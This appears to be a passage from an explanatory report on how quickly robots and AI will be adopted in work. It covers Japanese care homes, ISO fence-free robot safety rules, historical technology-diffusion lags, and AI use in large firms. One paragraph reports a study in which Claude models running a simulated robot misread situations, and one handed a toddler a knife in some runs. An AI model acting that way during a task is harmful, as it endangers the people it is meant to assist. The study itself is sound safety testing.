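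Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied several hundred Japanese nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Homes with robots employed more care workers than similar homes without them, mainly on part-time and other flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned somewhat less per month, perhaps because monitoring sensors reduced the number of night shifts. A growing home might buy robots while hiring more people, so the economists compared regions with more and less generous subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from that of growth. In later work, they found that homes with robots used physical restraints less and their residents had fewer pressure sores.

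These results suggest that robots in care have so far eased a shortage of workers rather than replaced them. Staffing rules would also limit any replacement. Japanese care homes generally need one care worker for every three residents. Since 2024 the government has let some private homes that use such technology employ 10% fewer, so a home with 90 residents could have 27 care workers instead of 30.

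### Safety near people

A robot strong enough to lift a resident or a car part can also injure the person next to it, so most industrial robots work behind fences, and Amazon's Vulcan works in a zone without people. Working without a fence is central to the idea of a general-purpose robot. Physical collaboration and assistance, such as guiding a person or sharing a load, is among the capabilities that most affect the MIT index's ranking.

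The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, which the standards body ISO revised in 2025, describes two common ways to work without a fence. One is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the required distance is

S = v(t + b) + ut + s + C

Here v is the speed at which a person approaches, usually taken as 1.6 metres a second, and u is the robot's speed. The robot takes t seconds to react and b seconds to brake, and it travels a distance s while braking. C is an allowance for outstretched arms and sensor errors.

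Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and brakes in 0.5 seconds over 0.25 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, it must keep about 1.5 metres from people. At twice the speed and with the same brakes, it needs 1 second and 1 metre to brake, and must keep about 3.2 metres away. A fast robot in a narrow corridor would have to stop whenever somebody walked past.

Under the other method, a robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure of any contact stay below limits set for each part of the body. Such robots are usually light, move slowly and carry little. Both methods slow down machines that are already several times slower than people.

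The standard response to danger is to cut a robot's power, but a humanoid balancing on two legs falls over without power, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. Until such a standard is in force, a factory that wants humanoids next to its workers has to make its own case that they are safe, which adds to the cost of each installation. A humanoid on a wheeled base, such as Reflex, avoids much of the problem but can't climb stairs.

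A robot that obeys limits on force and distance can still do something foolish. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. When the same situations were described in writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a real robot would make such a mistake. A nursing home would still need that evidence, and written tests can't provide it.

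## Historical averages and forecasts of rapid automation

One forecast extrapolates past prices to estimate that robots will need 40 years to become worth buying for a tenth of all work. Other forecasters start from how long earlier technologies took to spread. Economists have measured this across more than a hundred countries and found averages of about four decades, but those averages don't measure how long a workplace takes to change.

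### What a 45-year lag measures

Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention (the 2008 version of the study gave 47). Later studies used similar methods with more technologies. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, found 41 years for 31 technologies.

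Reliable records of a country's first tractor or telephone are rare, so the economists estimate the date of arrival from how use grew afterwards. In simplified form, they describe a country's use of a technology as

y(t) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The term a captures how intensively the country uses the technology, while b and c set the shape of the curve. The last term, also a logarithm, rises steeply just after the technology arrives and flattens later. Suppose the technology was invented in 1900 and c is 1. In 1950, the last term adds 10% a year to growth in a country that first used the technology in 1940, but only 2.5% in a country that first used it in 1910. Faster growth at a given date therefore suggests that the technology arrived later.

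The lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, so it excludes the time needed to finish adopting it. Fink and colleagues date the tractor to 1892, and American farmers could buy petrol-driven models from 1902, so the American lag was about ten years. But the share of American farms with a tractor did not reach 90% of its ceiling until about 1960. The 45-year average lag is also too long for a rich country, because it includes places where tractors arrived many decades after they reached the United States. It is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time that American hospitals or warehouses will need.

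Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they started to use new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used them. On average, non-Western countries used technologies at 47% of the Western intensity. Their model of economic growth, which included both trends, reproduced about three quarters of the widening income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. The gap in intensity accounted for the part that opened in the twentieth century. How much people use a technology may therefore matter more for its economic effects than when it arrives.

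### Shorter lags for newer technologies

In their abstract, Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. But the only two technologies in their sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The average over all country estimates is about 55 years for technologies from before 1950 and 17 years for all later ones, so the 15-year figure seems to describe technologies since 1950.

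| Technology | Invention date used | Countries | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Car | 1885 | 60 | 39 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 86 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 21 | 37 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 63 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 32 | 2 |

Newer technologies have clearly arrived sooner, but the fastest ones are digital. Solar power and electric cars took about as long as nineteenth-century machines, and they may be the more relevant comparison for robots, which factories have to build and customers have to install.

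The choice of invention date explains some of the difference. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell and the electric car from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973, although drivers could buy electric cars before 1900. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after engineers had finished most of the work. Their 4G figures also count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it, so the figures can rise when a phone company puts up masts, even if no customer changes how they work.

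Lags also vary widely around the average. The kind of technology alone accounts for 58% of the variation, and the country alone for 28%. Forecasting by extending the downward trend is no safer than using the average. For a technology from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, the fitted trends give a lag of about ten years in advanced economies and eight in developing ones, whereas advanced economies have had the shorter lags for two centuries.

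### Generative AI compared with computers, the internet and electricity

Generative AI had almost no adoption lag, because its makers could offer it over the internet in most countries at once. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes after their mass-market launch in 1981. Electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities.

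The technologies in these comparisons required different amounts of new equipment. A farm needed a power line before it could use electricity, and a family had to buy a computer, whereas people who tried ChatGPT already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection. Appel and colleagues attribute much of AI's rapid spread to this existing equipment. Robots don't have the same advantage, so these figures are a better guide to the spread of AI scribes than to that of machines that load trucks.

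The pattern across countries resembles the one that Comin and Mestieri found. People in more than 150 countries use Anthropic's Claude, but use per working-age person is 4.6 times the world average in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria, a 23-fold difference. These figures cover one company's chatbot, and other products may be more popular in some countries.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work has changed. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and his co-author, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. They point out that the number had only doubled a year later, and that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so the slowdown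 did not last. Their other objection, that user numbers don't show how intensively people use the software, has held up better. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Use of these models rose only when ChatGPT began to choose the model for them.

### How deeply large companies use AI

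Companies' annual reports to regulators, in which the law forbids materially misleading statements, give a stricter measure. For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues collected every paragraph about AI in these reports from 2016 to 2025 for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms. They used a language model to score each firm from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). A score of 4 means that a firm uses AI in production and expects a financial result.

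In 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Technology companies made up about two thirds of the firms that scored 5, so only about 4% of non-technology firms had integrated AI that deeply. The percentages below are for software and four sectors with a lot of physical work.

| Sector | No current use | Exploring | Pilot or limited use | In production | Deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
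| Software and services | 0 | 0 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| Health care equipment and services | 6 | 11 | 51 | 26 | 6 |
| Transportation | 15 | 15 | 46 | 15 | 8 |
| Retailing | 24 | 12 | 53 | 6 | 6 |
| Capital goods (such as machinery) | 24 | 18 | 51 | 4 | 2 |

Some of these groups are small. The 8% in transportation appears to be one firm out of 13, and the one deeply integrated retailer is probably Amazon. The scores also depend on what companies choose to write. A hospital chain whose doctors all use AI scribes could get a low score if its annual report hardly mentions them, while FedEx scored 4 in 2024 for a passage describing tests of driverless vehicles and sorting robots. Still, the scores correlate at 0.76 across industries with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

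Both sides can use the 11% figure, which is low for a technology that so many people have tried. But the share of firms scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate of 0.54 a year. It would pass 50% in 2028 and take about eight years to go from 10% to 90%, as long as electronic records took in American hospitals. The ceiling is a guess, and other firms may follow a flatter curve than the technology firms, which produced much of the growth and will soon have little room to increase their share.

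Yu and colleagues found no significant association between firms' scores for depth of AI use and their revenue per employee. Technology firms with a score of 3 had an average profit margin of 12.4%, compared with 14.4% for those that reported no use and 17.4% for those with deep integration. This pattern fits the productivity J-curve, but it would also appear if the most profitable firms were the ones that could afford to integrate AI.

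### The argument that automation will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI research doesn't stall. They think AI affects the economy only when people use it, and that the obstacles to using it lie mostly outside the technology. The speed of research therefore matters little to their forecast, and neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model would change it.

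Safety is one such obstacle. The two researchers examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for instance whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because the failures of more complex models are hard to anticipate. Safety also limits how fast developers can learn from use. For example, a company testing driverless cars has to add them to the road gradually.

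Institutions are another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of delay. They also argue that AI usually speeds up the wrong step, because earlier software has already made the easy parts of office work fast, and what remains slow often depends on a regulator or another organisation.

These limits are partly desirable. Yu and colleagues describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society doesn't know whether a powerful technology will cause an irreversible disaster. Slow adoption is the best policy because every year without an accident is evidence that wider use is safe. Adoption should speed up as confidence grows, and it should start more slowly for more powerful technologies. The model is about what society should do, and a company racing competitors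 may choose differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument to AI's economic effects in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't need to reorganise a company first, so misuse can spread faster than productive use.

### The argument that capable AI will spread much faster

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, while studies of hospital software and criminal courts describe the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals' approval.

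The AI Futures Project also rejects hours of use as a measure, because a few minutes of advice can change a treatment plan or a government policy. It doubts that slow learning on the road is a permanent limit, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If future AI learned from as little experience as a teenager does, it would need far fewer miles to learn to drive. Someone would still have to verify that it drives safely, and it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car rarely kills people.

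The two camps disagree less about physical work than the titles of their work suggest. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them. Its forecast depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, apply the argument that automation will be rapid to physical work. In their scenario, AI first directs human workers, which requires few robots. Robots then take over the labour in factories that build more robots, and their number begins to grow exponentially. Much later, molecular-scale manufacturing could double the amount of physical labour within days. They describe the piece as a rough research note.

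*The industrial explosion* estimates that AI direction of human workers could by itself raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. The product of these factors is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the largest factor, the tripling, because they expect firms to reorganise slowly. Without the tripling, the gain would be fourfold.

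AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* makes another version of the argument, about the stage after that. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work, and argues that AGI could soon design and run the machines for physical work as well. Using official data on what each American industry buys from the others, the article estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew 9% in 2024. At that rate it would take 80 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with ten years if it doubled annually. The estimate applies to an economy that is already fully automated, so it doesn't cover how long automation would take.

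The think tank RethinkX reaches a similar conclusion from prices, arguing that buyers quickly abandon an old technology once a new one is much cheaper. This argument applies the threshold model with a steep fall in costs, and it holds once robots are cheap enough to install and supervise as well as to buy.

### Can AI do the integration work?

People who expect rapid automation respond to the historical record by arguing that earlier machines could not help install themselves. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could plan a new factory layout, write the control software, prepare the permit applications and train the staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, identifies this as a central disagreement.

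How much time AI would save depends on the work involved. Suppose an automated warehouse takes 36 months to open: 12 for design and software, 12 for construction and delivery of equipment, 6 for permits and negotiations with staff, and 6 for training and trial runs. If AI did the design and software instantly, the project would still take 24 months, making it 1.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to cut all four parts to 3.6 months in total. That would require faster construction, inspections and trial runs, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better AI can speed up the last two.

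The objection is weaker for small jobs such as teaching a robot arm to handle a new part, because that work is largely programming and testing. Small workshops might therefore benefit before large warehouses.

### New firms that bypass slow ones

If established companies can't reorganise, new ones might replace them. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, or countries with few regulations, could adopt AI early and outcompete more cautious rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Similarly, unit drive spread most easily in new plants.

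The spread of computers gives an idea of the pace. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to follow American employers by the year they first hired someone. Firms that started in 1978 or later had 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, while employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million. New firms therefore took twenty years to replace a large part of the economy. Much of this was ordinary business turnover, since new firms were common in most industries, including those that made little use of computers.

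AI may quicken this turnover. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which the number of new businesses rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can do many of the tasks of founding a company. Up to the first quarter of 2026, however, payroll data showed no difference in jobs at new or existing firms between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their model predicts no difference this early, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

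A new firm can avoid old habits more easily than it can avoid regulators or the need for sites and customers. Waymo did not have to persuade a taxi company to change, but it still needed permits and depots in every city it entered. Boldness can also backfire in physical work. Cruise lost its permits after one crash, which is evidence against the claim that the boldest users determine how fast automation spreads, at least where a state can take the machines off the road.

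### Problems with arguing from history

Studies of past technologies leave out most of the failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their average understates how long a typical invention takes to spread. Second Thoughts gives the Segway scooter, virtual reality and 3D printers as examples of products that fell far short of the excitement about them. A sample of successes is still the right one for a forecast that assumes AI will succeed.

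Average lags for recent technologies can also be too low, because they leave out countries that have not adopted the technology yet. The 37-year average for electric cars comes from only 21 countries with usable estimates, and it will rise if the others start later. The bias is probably smaller for 4G, since almost every country with an estimate had a lag of four years or less.

The age of an AI technology depends on when you start counting. In December 2026, driverless cars are 21 years old counting from Stanford's win in the 2005 desert race, but only six counting from the start of Waymo's public service in Phoenix. Similarly, a sceptic can correctly say that robots have had 65 years to spread, since General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, while an enthusiast can correctly say that robots able to follow spoken instructions have only just appeared. Anyone whose argument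 relies on a technology's age therefore needs to explain their choice of starting point.

The comparison also fails where old machines stayed as they were built. A tractor sold in 1925 never gained the ability to weed corn, but Waymo and Amazon can improve machines they already own by updating the software. Such updates weaken the limit that capital turnover sets on the speed of automation, and they remove a reason to delay buying, because early buyers get the improvements too.

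Rapidly falling hardware prices make fast adoption plausible in the long run, but they give companies a good reason to postpone buying now. The formula for the yearly cost of holding a tractor also applies to a robot. If a $100,000 robot loses 3% of its value in a year, holding it costs about $7,600 at 5% interest. If it loses 47%, the rate at which the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell, holding it costs about $49,500. Renting doesn't remove this cost, since the rental company has to charge for the loss in value, but the user no longer bears the risk of misjudging how fast prices will fall.

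Industry has also changed much faster under pressure. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned their factories over to war production. Using 1940s machinery, the country raised its output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. AI Frontiers expects the same pace from a fully automated economy.

The government bought everything those factories could make and gave them priority for materials and workers, so a plant didn't need to be cheaper than its rivals. Output of other goods fell to make room, and aircraft were a small industry at the start. The episode is good evidence that factories can change quickly when a government puts speed above cost, but it is weak evidence of how quickly companies that have to make a profit would change. Medicare's remote visits, which spread within weeks once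 the pandemic began, are a smaller example from health care. Automation could therefore spread much faster than the historical averages and the 40-year projection if there were a war or a race between countries to build robots.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Expert opinion doesn't help much in choosing between the two sides. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds to machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but to full automation of labour only by 2116. Both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording.

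Sarma and colleagues think the dispute about diffusion may be hard to settle gradually. People who expect rapid diffusion can always reply that slow adoption today isn't evidence against them, because current AI isn't capable enough to overcome the barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow diffusion, similarly don't change their view when AI gains new abilities, but they admit that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. That admission matters more now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

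The two sides nevertheless disagree about something measurable, the time between a system proving itself in real work and its routine use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this interval should stay about as long as it was for earlier software, however good newer systems are, whereas the AI Futures Project's view implies that it should shrink with each generation. Autonomous eye screening, which was still rare in American clinics five years after its authorisation, is a useful baseline. If the FDA authorised a system in 2026 and it became routine by 2028, that would support the AI Futures Project's view, provided that insurers paid no better for it than for eye screening.

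Other measurements bear more directly on physical work:

- The time and cost of installing a robot at a new site. If AI can do the integration work, both should fall faster than the price of the robot itself.
- The number of robots in paid work outside entertainment and research. A stock that doubles every eight years fits the slow view, and one that doubles every year or two would be hard to reconcile with it.
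- The share of non-technology firms with AI deeply integrated, now about 4%. A logistic curve with the growth rate of the whole index would take it to about 17% by 2028.
- The share of jobs at firms that started after 2022, compared with the twenty years that new firms needed to reach 42% in the computing era.

Comparing places would show which barrier matters. If driverless trucks spread quickly in Texas and slowly in a state with stricter rules, the law is probably the main limit. If they spread slowly in both, cost or the technology is a likelier explanation. Comparing hospitals that use the same software but receive different payments for it would help in the same way. Researchers can make these comparisons before there is an AI that can do everything.
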